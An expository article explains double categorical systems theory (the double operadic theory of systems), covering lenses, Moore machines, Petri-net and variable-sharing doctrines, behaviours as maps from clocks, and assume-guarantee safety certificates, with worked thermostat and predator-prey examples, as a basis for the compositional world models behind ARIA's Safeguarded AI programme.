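# Double categorical systems theory as a language for compositional world models

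## What is double categorical systems theory, and why does it need two kinds of arrows?

Double categorical systems theory is a mathematical framework for building models of complex systems out of smaller models, and for comparing one system with another. It is part of applied category theory, which applies category theory, an abstract algebra of composition, outside pure mathematics. David Jaz Myers started it in 2020. In 2025 he and Sophie Libkind, with colleagues at the Topos Institute, developed its current form, the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). A system can be almost anything with interacting parts, such as an electrical circuit, a set of differential equations, an automaton or an epidemic model.

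Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a power grid will stay stable. Differential equations describe the generators, the protective relays follow switching logic, demand and wind vary at random, and the controller may include a neural network. A factory similarly combines continuous chemistry with step-by-step control software. Each kind of behaviour has its own modelling language, and the proof has to cover them all. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann argues that committing to any single existing language would limit the range of applications from the start.

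ARIA is interested in such proofs because of AI. Ammann observes that AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months, while the means of checking it have not kept up. She expects the same gap in engineering and science. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a way to close this gap in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification states formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof covers only what the world model covers, so they ask for a model that includes every future effect relevant to the specification, and nobody writes a model that large in one piece.

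### Parts, interfaces and maps

An open system exchanges influence with its surroundings, whereas a closed system runs alone. Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, uses rabbits and foxes to show how open systems fit together. A rabbit population r breeds at a rate α, and predators eat it at a rate β:

dr/dt = αr − βr

The rates α and β come from outside, and the number r is visible from outside. Together they form the system's interface, the part through which all its interaction with other systems passes. Foxes f breed at a rate γ and die at a rate δ, so df/dt = γf − δf. To join the two, let the foxes determine how fast rabbits disappear, β = cf, and let the rabbits determine how fast foxes breed, γ = kr, where c and k are parameters. Substitution gives the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model:

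dr/dt = αr − cfr, df/dt = krf − δf

The two substitutions form a composition pattern, which is a rule for connecting systems through their interfaces. The pattern contains no population dynamics, and it can connect any other pair of systems with the same interfaces.

A map of systems compares two systems instead of connecting them. For example, a stopwatch is a system whose single variable s obeys ds/dt = 1. A map from the stopwatch to the predator–prey system assigns numbers of rabbits r(s) and foxes f(s) to each reading s. The map must respect the dynamics of both systems, which means that r(s) and f(s) solve the predator–prey equations, so a solution is the same thing as such a map. Likewise, a steady state of an automaton is a map to it from a system with only one state. Other maps send a detailed model to a coarser one, or include a subsystem in a larger system.

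Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, list five basic ideas behind the whole field of categorical systems theory:

1. A system interacts with its environment through an interface, which one can describe separately from the system.
2. All interaction goes through the interface, so an outside observer needs to know only what happens there.
3. Systems interact through ongoing processes that connect their interfaces. A composition pattern is an especially simple process, for example one with no state.
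4. Given such a process and component systems with matching interfaces, one can derive the composite system.
5. One can derive certain behaviours and facts about the composite from those of its components and the process that connects them. A method for doing so is a compositionality theorem.

As Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021) points out, programmers and hardware designers have long worked by the first two, though this is less common in the sciences. The fifth comes with a qualification, since knowing the parts does not always tell us everything the whole will do. In those cases, Libkind and Myers propose deriving the behaviours that do follow from the parts and studying the rest.

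### From functions to double categories

The function f(x) = 1/(1 − x²) is undefined at x = 1, so it cannot take its input from a function that always returns 1. Category theory prevents such mismatches by including in each function's definition its domain (the set of permitted inputs) and its codomain (the set in which its outputs lie). Two functions compose exactly when the codomain of the first is the domain of the second.

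A category has objects, arrows that each run from one object to another, and a rule for composing arrows that meet end to end. Composition is associative, so it doesn't matter how a chain of arrows is bracketed, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with another arrow. Arrows can be things other than functions, such as circuits. A circuit with three dangling wires on the left and two on the right can be an arrow from "three wires" to "two wires", and joining the wires composes it with another circuit. A functor R translates one category into another in a way that respects composition: R(g∘f) = R(g)∘R(f), where g∘f means "f, then g". In an example from Topos Institute, a functor sends each circuit to the relation between voltages and currents at its terminals. One can then work out the relation for a large circuit from the relations for its pieces, which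 is a compositionality theorem in its simplest form.

Connecting two circuits is a different operation from comparing them, however, and an ordinary category has only one kind of arrow. A double category has objects, tight arrows, loose arrows, and squares that link the two kinds of arrows. In an example from Corfield (2025), *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, the objects are sets, the tight arrows are functions, and the loose arrows are relations. Given a relation R between sets X and Y, a relation S between X′ and Y′, and functions f from X to X′ and g from Y to Y′, there is a square if R(x, y) implies S(f(x), g(y)) for all x and y.

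Let R relate employees to the cities where they have worked, and S relate firms to the countries where they operate. Let f send each employee to their present employer and g send each city to its country. The square exists if every employee's present firm operates in every country where that employee has worked. It does not exist if, for example, one employee worked in Lyon for a previous employer and their present firm does not operate in France.

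Squares can be composed side by side or one above another, and a block of four has the same composite whether its rows or its columns are composed first. Corfield says that in the theory of systems, the loose direction concerns composition and the tight direction concerns behaviour. Libkind and Myers take interfaces as objects, composition patterns as loose arrows, maps of interfaces as tight arrows, and maps of systems as squares. A system is also a loose arrow, from a blank placeholder to the system's interface. Following it with a composition pattern gives another arrow from the placeholder to an interface, which is a new system.

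The second kind of arrow becomes useful when squares combine. Suppose r(t) solves the rabbit equation for some given β(t), and f(t) solves the fox equation for some given γ(t). Each solution is a map of systems. If β(t) = cf(t) and γ(t) = kr(t) at every moment, the maps agree with the composition pattern, and together they solve the predator–prey model. This agreement is a square, and placing it next to the square for the parts yields the square for the whole. The same step applies to maps that simplify systems. If each part maps to a simpler part and the wirings match, the whole maps to the simpler whole. Libkind and Myers call a collection of systems and maps with this structure a module of systems.

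The names "tight" and "loose" refer to how strictly the arrows compose. Tight composition is strictly associative, while loose composition is associative only up to isomorphism, so two bracketings give results that have the same structure but need not be equal. Baez (2025) explains in *Double Categories of Open Systems* that this suits physical assembly because gluing two circuits determines the combined circuit only up to a relabelling of its nodes. If all relabelled copies were treated as a single circuit, it would no longer make sense to refer to a particular node. Marco Grandis and Robert Paré introduced double categories with one strict and one weak direction in 1999, without this use in mind.

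### What the older approaches leave out

Before DOTS, by Libkind and Myers's account, category theorists relied mainly on two structures. One is the operad, which resembles a category whose arrows may have several inputs. Its objects are interfaces, and an arrow w: I₁, …, Iₙ → J is a pattern for wiring n systems into one system with interface J. An algebra for the operad supplies the systems themselves. It gives a set S(I) of systems for each interface I, and for each pattern w a function

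S(w): S(I₁) × … × S(Iₙ) → S(J)

that takes the components and returns the composite. In the predator–prey case w is the pair of substitutions, and S(w) turns the two separate equations into the joint model. The wiring is an object in its own right, which a modeller can draw, store and reuse on other systems.

The other structure is the symmetric monoidal category, in which systems are the arrows. A system s: I → O has an input interface I and an output interface O. Systems compose in series by connecting the output of one to the input of the next, and a product operation places them side by side. There is no separate object for the wiring.

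Both structures, in their basic form, lack maps between systems. Anyone who wants proofs needs these maps to express that a model requiring little computation faithfully stands in for one requiring more, that a trajectory belongs to a system, or that a Lyapunov function (a certificate of stability) exists for it. In 2017, John Baez and colleagues extended the operadic approach by replacing each set S(I) with a category, which adds maps between systems that share the interface I. Katis, Sabadini and Walters had used bicategories, which have arrows between arrows, to similar effect in 1997. Neither extension includes maps between systems with different interfaces, such as the stopwatch and the predator–prey model. A map between those two has to give the values of α, c, k and δ at each reading, as well as the numbers of animals. The theory of coalgebras treats maps in depth but mostly leaves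 out the composition of systems.

### Systems as arrows

Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis removed the restriction on interfaces by using double categories in another way, and Baez's survey covers related work. The objects are again interfaces, but every open system is a loose arrow from one interface to another, and squares are maps between open systems. The standard construction is the structured cospan, which consists of a system and maps into it from two simpler objects, its interfaces.

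Corfield illustrates the gluing with an epidemic model built from two Petri nets, which are diagrams of stocks and the events that convert one stock into another. In the first net, susceptible people become infected, and in the second, infected people recover. Joining the nets at the "infected" stock they share produces the susceptible–infected–recovered model.

Baez notes that composing systems by inputs and outputs assumes that one system affects another without being affected in return, which is at best approximately true in nature. The cospan approach avoids this assumption by gluing shared variables. It also has a long record of worked examples, including circuits, Markov processes, chemical reaction networks and the stock-flow diagrams used in public health.

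Libkind and Myers reply that composing systems only in series and side by side is too restrictive, because it leads modellers to design each interface for a particular connection. They cite a diagram by Baez and Jade Master in which one place of a Petri net carries two labels so that it can join two different places of another net. For modular design, they want an interface that is fixed once and can be used in many later connections. They also object that the format assumes a clean division into input and output. Baez has a good answer to this objection, since the division can be pure convention and the formalism lets wires bend, split and join. The point about labels is harder to dismiss, and Baez himself grants that operads allow more general patterns than end-to-end gluing.

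Libkind and Myers show how to repackage structured cospans as a module of systems by giving each system a single interface and using cospans of interfaces as the composition patterns. Myers's *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory* places structured and decorated cospans inside DOTS as "port-plugging" systems. The choice then depends on whether a modeller wants the wiring diagram as a separate thing to work with, and has little to do with mathematical power.

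### From 2020 to 2026

Capucci (2025), in *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, lists four bodies of earlier work that the theory distils: coalgebraic automata theory, operads of string diagrams, bicategories of transition systems and double categories of structured cospans. Myers's 2020 paper put wirings and trajectories into one double category, with wirings drawn down the page and comparisons across it. DOTS uses the opposite convention. The paper's main theorem concerns behaviours that can be described by maps out of a fixed test system, such as trajectories, steady states and periodic orbits. When sorted by what shows at the interface, these behaviours combine by the rules of matrix multiplication.

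Myers expanded the material into a book, *Categorical Systems Theory*, and Baez cites a September 2023 draft of it. Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* page lists the book as open-access, but it was still unpublished in July 2026. The DOTS paper came out in July 2025 with funding from ARIA, whose *Safeguarded AI* page lists a project by Myers on the theory. The 2020 paper covered systems with inputs and outputs, and DOTS also covers systems that share variables or are glued together at ports.

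*Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (Lambert, Myers and Patterson, 2026) describes and repairs a flaw in the 2020 paper, whose examples put spans in the tight direction, where composition must be strict. A span from A to B is a set P with one function to A and another to B, like a relation in which two things can be related in several ways. Composing spans means collecting matching pairs, so composing three in a row yields either ((p, q), r) or (p, (q, r)), depending on which two are composed first. These hold the same information but are not equal, so spans belong in the loose direction. Libkind and Myers had already avoided the problem in 2025 with "double barrels", which pack two double categories and the loose arrows from one to the other into a single double category. The 2026 paper adds a more direct repair, the twisted double functor, which sends tight arrows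 to loose ones and loose arrows to tight ones. Lambert and colleagues construct a passage from double barrels to the corresponding twisted functors and another back, and they conjecture but do not prove that the two passages undo each other.

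## How does it compose dynamical systems?

The central definition of DOTS is the module of systems. Libkind and Myers borrow the word "module" from algebra, where the elements of a ring act on the elements of a module by multiplication. In a module of systems, composition patterns act on systems by coupling them. The definition has six ingredients:

1. Interfaces, with maps from one interface to another.
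2. Composition patterns. Each runs from an inner interface, where the parts attach, to an outer interface, which belongs to the finished assembly.
3. Systems, each with an interface.
4. Maps of systems. Each comes with a map between the interfaces of the two systems.
5. A parallel product, written ∥, which places two systems or two interfaces side by side without any interaction.
6. An action, which takes a system with interface I and a pattern from I to J and gives a system with interface J.

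To couple several systems, one forms their parallel product, whose interface is I₁ ∥ … ∥ Iₙ, and then applies a pattern from that interface to J. The pattern therefore specifies all the interaction between the systems. Applying two patterns in turn gives the same system, up to isomorphism, as applying their composite, so an engineer can build a subassembly first and install it later.

The module also has maps between patterns, which are squares with patterns on two opposite sides and maps of interfaces on the other two. These squares let maps of systems compose along the same patterns as systems do, as the solutions for rabbits and foxes did.

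### Machines and wirings as lenses

A Moore machine has a set S of states, a set A of actions that it can receive and a set O of observations that it can show. Two functions describe how it works:

v: S → O, u: S × A → S

The view v gives the observation for each state, and the update u gives the next state from the current state and an action. The machine's interface is the pair (A, O).

A wiring that turns a machine with interface (A₁, O₁) into one with interface (A₂, O₂) also consists of two functions:

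w: O₁ → O₂, w♯: O₁ × A₂ → A₁

The function w determines what the new machine shows, and w♯ determines which action reaches the old machine, given what that machine currently shows and an action from outside. Such a pair is a lens from (A₁, O₁) to (A₂, O₂). Capucci and Myers (2026) point out in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that a Moore machine is itself a lens, from (S, S) to (A, O), with v as its outward function and u as its inward function.

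Lenses compose. If t and t♯ form a lens from (A₂, O₂) to (A₃, O₃), the composite has these outward and inward functions:

o ↦ t(w(o))

(o, a) ↦ w♯(o, t♯(w(o), a))

Observations travel outward through w and then t, while actions travel inward through t♯ and then w♯. Now replace the inner lens by a machine with view v and update u, and let w and w♯ be the wiring around it. The composite is a machine with the same states and these two functions:

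view: s ↦ w(v(s))

update: (s, a) ↦ u(s, w♯(v(s), a))

The machine outputs an observation, and the wiring combines it with the outside action to produce an inner action, which the machine uses to update its state. To couple several machines, we apply the same operation to their parallel product.

### A room and a thermostat

A heated room makes a small example (the author's own illustration, like its variations below). The room's state is a whole-number temperature T, which it shows. Its action is a heater signal:

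v(T) = T, u(T, on) = T + 2, u(T, off) = T − 1

This is a lens from (ℤ, ℤ) to ({on, off}, ℤ), where ℤ is the set of whole numbers. The thermostat's state is a signal h, which it also shows. Its action is a temperature reading x:

v(h) = h, u(h, x) = on if x < 20, and off otherwise

This is a lens from ({on, off}, {on, off}) to (ℤ, {on, off}). In the parallel product, the state is a pair (T, h), and the machine still waits for a heater signal and a reading from outside. The feedback wiring supplies both from the machine's own observations. It shows only the temperature to the outside, and its one outside action is a tick of time:

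w(T, h) = T, w♯((T, h), tick) = (h, T)

Composing the lenses gives a machine that shows T and has this update:

(T, h) ↦ (T + 2 if h is on or T − 1 if h is off, on if T < 20 or off if T ≥ 20)

Both parts use the values from before the tick. Starting at 19 degrees with the heater off, the machine runs as follows:

(19, off) → (18, on) → (20, on) → (22, off) → (21, off) → (20, off) → (19, off)

This is a cycle of six steps, and every other starting state eventually leads into it. Neither part would cycle under a constant input. The room would warm or cool forever, and the thermostat would settle after one step. The temperature strays as far as 18 and 22 because each reading affects the heater signal only at the next tick.

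The same example shows how the squares work. If the room alone starts at 19 and receives the signals off, on, on, off, off, off, its temperatures are 19, 18, 20, 22, 21, 20. If the thermostat alone starts at off and receives those temperatures, it produces those signals. Each behaviour is a map from a machine that cycles through six states into one of the parts. The two maps fit the wiring because each part receives what the other outputs, so the square combines them into a map into the coupled machine. This map is the coupled machine's six-step cycle. Someone still has to find a matching pair of behaviours before the square can combine them.

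### What counts as a change of state

Capucci and Myers generalise Moore machines in two ways. The available actions may depend on the current observation, so that a single set A becomes a family of sets A_o, one for each observation o. Also, the update no longer has to give the next state. It gives an element of a set T_sS, the possible changes from state s. (This T has nothing to do with temperature.) Different choices of T_sS give different kinds of dynamics:

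| Possible changes T_sS | What the update gives | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| S itself | the next state | ordinary Moore machine |
| subsets of S | the set of possible next states | nondeterministic Moore machine |
| probability distributions on S | the chance of each next state | partially observable Markov process |
| tangent vectors to S at s | a rate of change | differential equations ds/dt = u(s, a) |

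A tangency fixes such a choice. It consists of a fibration π: E → B and a section T: B → E. B is a category of spaces, and over each space O, the category E contains the families of actions indexed by the points of O. Because π is a fibration, we can pull a family back along a map of spaces. For instance, the view v: S → O turns a family of actions over observations into a family over states, in which state s gets the actions A_{v(s)}. The section T assigns each state space its family of possible changes. Myers gave this definition in 2020 under the name "dynamical system doctrine", but "doctrine" now has a wider meaning.

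The room's wiring stays the same when its dynamics change. Suppose the heater fails to ignite one time in ten. From 18 degrees with the heater on, the room then goes to 20 with probability 0.9 and to 17 with probability 0.1. The thermostat is treated as a random machine whose transitions have probability 1. With the same wiring as before, the coupled system goes from (18, on) to (20, on) with probability 0.9 and to (17, on) with probability 0.1.

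The parallel product also needs a rule that turns a pair of changes into a change of the pair. For probability distributions, Capucci and Myers use the independent product, so parts in parallel do not share a source of randomness. If the same wind drives a turbine and cools the houses that the turbine heats, a modeller has to include the wind as a separate component and connect it to both.

There are also maps between tangencies, which translate whole modules of systems. Libkind and Myers cite the Euler method, which replaces ds/dt = u(s, a) by steps of a small length ε:

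s ↦ s + εu(s, a)

Because this is a map of tangencies, discretising the parts and then coupling them gives the same machine as coupling them first and then discretising. This result does not bound the approximation error, which still depends on ε and the equations. Libkind and Myers expect the more accurate Runge–Kutta methods to fit the same scheme, but do not prove it.

### Three doctrines

A doctrine is a general recipe for producing a module of systems from simpler data. The doctrine of generalised Moore machines takes a tangency and produces machines that compose by lenses. Libkind and Myers add two doctrines for systems without a fixed division into inputs and outputs. Lambert and colleagues describe the general procedure as first building a double category whose loose arrows are partially coupled systems, then restricting it so that some of these arrows serve as systems and others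 as patterns.

The port-plugging doctrine covers systems that can be glued together, such as circuit diagrams and Petri nets. A Petri net has stocks, called species, and events, called transitions. For example, an infection is a transition that uses up one susceptible and one infected person and produces two infected people. An open Petri net also has an interface, which is a finite set of ports, and a function that assigns a species to each port.

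In the epidemic model, the infection net and the recovery net have two ports each. The pattern that joins them has three junctions, one for both "infected" ports and one for each of the other two ports. Each of the three outer ports points to a different junction. Species at the same junction merge, and the transitions stay the same. In symbols, the pattern is a pair of functions, 2 + 2 → 3 ← 3, where each number stands for a set of that size.

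Libkind and Myers give two maps out of the finished model. The first is an abstraction that sends both susceptible and recovered people to "susceptible" in a model without lasting immunity. The second embeds the model in a larger one in which infected people may also die.

A Petri net is a diagram that has no dynamics until someone adds rates. Baez describes a map of double categories that turns open Petri nets with rates into open systems of differential equations. Where two nets share a population, their contributions to its rate of change add up. For example, if x people are susceptible and y are infected, the infection net contributes axy to dy/dt and the recovery net contributes −by, where a and b are the rates.

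The variable-sharing doctrine follows the control theorist Jan Willems, who described a system by the set of all behaviours that its variables can have. Composing two systems means keeping only the combinations of behaviours that agree on the shared variables. The room becomes the set of all pairs of a temperature sequence and a signal sequence in which the temperature rises by 2 after "on" and falls by 1 after "off". The thermostat becomes the set of pairs in which each signal after the first is "on" exactly when the previous temperature was below 20. The coupled system consists of the pairs in both sets, and only one of these, the six-step cycle, starts at (19, off).

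Systems that share variables can also place conflicting requirements on them. *An Algebra of Resource Sharing Machines* (Libkind, 2020) gives the example of one machine that cycles through the states 0, 1, 2, 3 and another that cycles through 0, 1, 2. Their states must always be both odd or both even. When both machines are in state 2, the first must go to 3 and the second to 0, so the composite has no next state. This cannot happen when lenses couple deterministic Moore machines, because the composite update is again a function defined on every state and action.

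Libkind and Myers also place Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics in the variable-sharing doctrine. In *Composing “flavoured” Petri nets*, Myers (2025) announced another doctrine for several varieties of Petri net.

### Wiring diagrams as free patterns

The patterns in these doctrines can do more than connect parts. A lens can apply any function to the signals that pass through it, and a pattern for Petri nets can contain its own transitions. A modeller could therefore hide a whole component inside what looks like a connection. Libkind and Myers show how to restrict a doctrine to its free patterns, which use only the operations common to all patterns of that doctrine.

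For Moore machines, these operations are copying, discarding and reordering signals. The free lenses are exactly the directed wiring diagrams, in which each input of a part takes its value from a single source. For port-plugging and variable sharing, the free patterns are the undirected wiring diagrams, which only group ports into junctions. Under this restriction, Petri nets can be glued at species but not along transitions. A wiring diagram thus does not depend on any particular properties of the signals or species it connects, so the same diagram works for automata, differential equations and Markov processes.

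The feedback wiring of the room is free in this sense, but the predator–prey pattern is not, because the substitution β = cf multiplies two signals. Drawing that pattern requires a box for multiplication on the wires. Libkind and Myers allow such boxes if the modeller declares in advance which functions may appear.

One of their examples shows why this matters. They take two machines that each store one binary digit and add their input to it modulo 2. The outside input goes to the machine for the low digit, whose output goes to the machine for the high digit. They call the result a counter modulo 4, and it does count 00, 01, 10, 11 if the input is always 1. With input 0, a counter should stand still, but here the high digit flips at every step as long as the low digit is 1. The lens formula composes the machines correctly as wired, but the wiring passes on the low digit where a counter needs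 a carry. A correct carry is 1 only when the low digit and the input are both 1, and wires alone cannot compute that.

### Joining models of different kinds

Describing the power grid requires several kinds of model at once, but each doctrine unifies systems that compose in one way. Libkind and Myers deliberately keep the definition of a doctrine minimal. They do not study a category of doctrines, and their paper has no general theorem for coupling systems from different doctrines. Several partial workarounds exist.

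Within the doctrine of generalised Moore machines, a modeller can translate every component into one kind of dynamics. For example, the Euler method turns a generator's differential equations into a discrete-time machine. The modeller can then treat this as a random machine whose outcomes have probability one, and couple it to both a switching controller and a model of demand. This can already be done on paper, but the Euler method introduces approximation error.

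Libkind's 2020 paper combines two ways of coupling systems, passing one system's output to another as an input and having systems share variables. In her predator–prey example, one pair of equations describes growth and another describes decline. Within each pair, one equation takes the other's population as an input. The two pairs then share both populations, and their rates of change add up to the Lotka–Volterra model. Her main theorem puts both ways into a single algebra. She works this out separately for differential equations and for nondeterministic automata, so the algebra does not connect an automaton to a differential equation.

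In *Foam diagrams*, Myers (2023) proposes a way to combine port-plugging with another doctrine. Each port of a graph or Petri net carries an interface for a local system, such as a Moore machine. When several ports meet at a junction, the pattern must also specify how to wire together the local systems there. In the simplest case, each place carries only a number, and gluing two places adds their numbers.

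The aim is a theory of hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden jumps. Myers defined the patterns but left maps between such systems for later, and he was unsure how to include guards, the conditions that trigger a jump. A thermostat, for example, switches the moment the temperature crosses 20 degrees. Protective relays in a power grid work similarly, so this is a serious gap for modeling the grid.

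Variable sharing may offer a more general way to combine models from different doctrines. In his talk on general systems theory, Myers explains that one can translate any kind of system into a Willems-style system by taking its behaviours to be the maps into it from a fixed test system. One could therefore take the behaviours of each model, whatever its doctrine, and require them to agree on the shared variables. However, the translation is sometimes only lax, so combining the behaviours of the parts may miss some behaviours of the whole, and a safety proof must cover all of them. The models also need a common notion of time. A differential equation has a state at every real-numbered moment and a Moore machine only at each tick, so the modeller must first decide when the two must agree.

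## Can it prove that a whole is safe from facts about its parts?

A system is safe if none of its behaviours reaches a bad state. A proof that starts from the parts therefore needs a definition of behaviour that works for every kind of system, and a rule for combining the behaviours of parts. In DOTS, a behaviour is a map from a clock system.

### Behaviours as maps from a clock

For Moore machines, the basic clock has the states 0, 1, 2 and so on. It shows its state and moves from n to n + 1 at each tick. A map from this clock to a machine with view v and update u picks a state sₙ, an observation oₙ and an action aₙ for every n. The map respects the dynamics exactly when, for every n,

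v(sₙ) = oₙ, u(sₙ, aₙ) = sₙ₊₁

This is a trajectory of the machine, together with the inputs that produce it. The one-state system and the six-state cycle used earlier are also clocks, for steady states and six-step cycles respectively.

Myers proved the compositionality theorem for clocks that show their entire state. Let s be a machine, or several machines in parallel, and let w be a wiring around it. The behaviours of the coupled machine correspond one-to-one with pairs of a behaviour of s and a behaviour of the outer interface compatible with it under w. For differential equations, this means that solving the parts in terms of their parameters and then substituting gives the same solutions as substituting first and then solving. Myers suggested that this could speed up the simulation of large models with many copies of one part, but left that for later work.

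Steady states are the simplest case, and Spivak (2015), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, had already treated them. He was looking for a way around the exponential growth of the state space as systems are joined. For each machine, write a matrix M whose entry M(a, o) is the number of steady states with input a and output o. If the output of machine 1 feeds machine 2, a steady state of the pair consists of one steady state of each, and the two must agree on the signal m between them. The number of these is

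M(a, o) = Σₘ M₁(a, m) M₂(m, o)

which is matrix multiplication. The matrices are only as large as the sets of signals, however many states the machines have. The heated room has no steady state, because its temperature changes at every tick whatever the heater does. Its matrix contains only zeros, so no thermostat of any design can bring the room to rest.

If the clock hides part of its state, the parts may not account for every behaviour of the whole. The author's own example is a clock that alternates between two states and always shows the same blank. There is no map from this clock to a machine that alternates between 0 and 1 and shows its digit, because the clock's output is constant and the machine's is not. Adding a wiring that discards the digit gives a new machine that shows only a blank, and there are two maps from the clock to this new machine. Neither comes from a behaviour of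 the original machine.

### Random systems

The counting clock does not work for random machines. Each of its states has one certain successor, so a map from it can only follow transitions that have probability 1. If the heater fails to ignite one time in ten, the clock gives no trajectory through (18, on).

Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, explains why a trajectory has to include the joint distribution of the states at different times, not just the probabilities at each moment. Suppose one person tosses a coin every minute, while another tosses a coin once and then turns it over every minute. At any given moment, both coins show heads with probability 1/2, but the second coin never shows the same face twice in a row, while the first often does.

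Wang makes every source of randomness an explicit extra input to an otherwise deterministic machine or wiring. To combine a part with its surroundings, he assumes the two are independent given the signals that pass between them. This yields a joint distribution for each stretch of time, but the distributions for a shorter and a longer stretch need not agree. He found simple cases where they disagree, though he thinks the trajectories people use in practice probably avoid the problem.

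*Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by changing the clock. In the simpler version, the clock's state is a list of random seeds, and each tick adds a new one. A map from this clock computes the machine's state from the seeds so far, as a computer simulation would. The other version fixes a probability space and a filtration, which specifies what information is available at each time. The paper proves that maps from this clock are exactly the classical trajectories. These are random sequences in which, given all the information up to time n, the next state has the distribution u(sₙ, aₙ). Because each trajectory lives on one probability space, its distributions over different stretches of time always agree.

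The result requires wirings and interface maps to be deterministic, though systems may be random. A modeller who wants a noisy sensor between the room and the thermostat can put the noise into the thermostat's update. They can also make the sensor a separate machine, but this delays the reading by one tick.

The compositionality theorem also applies to the new clock, but valid trajectories of two machines do not always form a valid trajectory of their parallel product. If both machines draw on the same seed, each may follow its own law while their joint behaviour breaks the independence that the product requires.

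For nondeterministic machines, Lynch and colleagues use a clock that adds an arbitrary element to the list instead of a random one. They know of no established definition of behaviour to compare the result with, and they leave readers to judge whether the result is useful. Stochastic differential equations, which describe continuous random change such as fluctuating wind, do not yet have a clock or a complete systems theory.

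### Assumptions and guarantees

A safety proof must cover every run of a system, not just the single run that a trajectory describes. The standard tool is an invariant, a condition that holds at every step if it holds at the start. A part of a larger system rarely has a useful invariant that holds for all inputs, because bad inputs can drive it into any state. Amir Pnueli's assume-guarantee reasoning, from 1985, therefore gives each part an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. In *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning* (2025), Myers announced a version for DOTS, which he and Capucci worked out in April 2026.

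In the notation of Capucci and Myers, φ is a condition on states, α an assumption about actions and γ a guarantee about observations. A machine is certified if, for all s and a,

φ(s) and α(a) imply φ(u(s, a))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

So if the machine starts in a state that satisfies φ and its inputs always satisfy α, then its states always satisfy φ and its outputs always satisfy γ.

A wiring also needs a certificate. Let α₁ and γ₁ be the assumption and guarantee of the inner interface, and α₂ and γ₂ those of the outer one. The wiring is certified if, for every inner observation o and outer action a,

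γ₁(o) and α₂(a) imply α₁(w♯(o, a))

γ₁(o) implies γ₂(w(o))

The parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside must together ensure that every part receives acceptable inputs. The parts' guarantees must also imply the whole's guarantee.

Capucci and Myers derive two proof rules:

- **COMP**: if the wiring and all the parts are certified, the coupled system is certified, and its condition on states is the conjunction of the parts' conditions.
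- **SUBST**: if there is a map σ from a machine S to a certified machine S′ with condition φ′, then S is certified with the condition φ′(σ(s)). Its assumption and guarantee come from those of S′ in the same way, through the map of interfaces.

The order of events keeps COMP from being circular, even though each part relies on guarantees from the others. If all the parts satisfy their conditions now, their present outputs satisfy the guarantees. The wiring then delivers acceptable inputs, so the next states satisfy the conditions as well.

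SUBST lets an engineer check a simple model and carry the result back to a detailed one. Suppose a detailed model of the room also records how long the heater has been on. Forgetting that record gives a map from the detailed model to the original one, so every certificate for the original model also holds for the detailed model.

For ordinary Moore machines, these conditions are close to what engineers already use, and Capucci and Myers cite earlier assume-guarantee work on such machines. They contribute a general construction in which a certified machine is itself a Moore machine, built from sets that carry conditions and functions that preserve them. COMP is then the composition of lenses. The same construction covers other tangencies, given a suitable rule for when a change of state counts as safe. For a nondeterministic machine, the rule can require that every possible next state satisfy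 φ.

Here is a small case (the author's own), in which x′ and y′ are the next values of x and y:

x′ = 0.5x + 0.25y, y′ = 0.5y + 0.5x

Treat x and y as separate machines that show their states. The x-machine has an input a in place of y, and the y-machine has an input b in place of x. The certificate has four checks:

1. The x-machine guarantees |x| ≤ 1 and assumes |a| ≤ 2. Then |0.5x + 0.25a| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the condition is preserved.
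2. The y-machine guarantees |y| ≤ 1 and assumes |b| ≤ 1. Then |0.5y + 0.5b| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so this condition is preserved too.
3. The wiring sets a = y and b = x. From |y| ≤ 1 follows |a| ≤ 2, and from |x| ≤ 1 follows |b| ≤ 1, so both assumptions hold.
4. The whole shows x and y and has no input except the tick. Its guarantee, that both absolute values are at most 1, is the conjunction of the parts' guarantees.

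By COMP, a system that starts with both values between −1 and 1 stays there forever. The x-machine tolerates larger inputs than it receives, so an engineer could replace the y-machine with any other that assumes |b| ≤ 1 and guarantees only |y| ≤ 2. The x-machine's certificate would still hold, and the whole would still guarantee |x| ≤ 1.

### When separate conditions are not enough

COMP is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe system. It is also incomplete, because some safe systems have no certificate of this form. The room and thermostat are one such system (again the author's own example). From (19, off), the temperature always stays between 18 and 22. Suppose a condition on T and a separate condition on h prove this. Both must hold in every state on the six-step cycle, so the condition on T allows 18 to 22 and the condition on h allows both on and off.

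The two conditions together then also admit (18, off), which the system never reaches from (19, off). From (18, off) the temperature falls to 17, and from (17, off) to 16, and so on without end, so the condition on T must admit every lower temperature. It must also admit every higher one, because (21, on) leads to 23, (22, on) leads to 24, and so on. The only pair of separate conditions that works allows all temperatures and so proves nothing.

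The system is safe because the heater is on whenever the temperature is 18 and off whenever it is 21 or 22, which is a fact about T and h jointly. One can list the six states of the cycle and check that each leads to another on the list. This certifies the room and thermostat as a single part, which COMP can use in a model of a whole building. How much work COMP saves depends on where the engineer divides the system. The more closely the parts depend on one another's states, the larger the pieces that someone has to check as a whole.

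### Certificates for differential equations

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace the yes-or-no conditions by quantities. A storage function φ is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so it measures how far the system is from rest. The functions α and γ measure inputs and outputs in the same way, and "implies" becomes "is at least as large as". A certificate for ds/dt = u(s, a) requires

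α(a) ≥ dφ/dt + φ(s) − λ(φ(s))

φ(s) ≥ γ(v(s))

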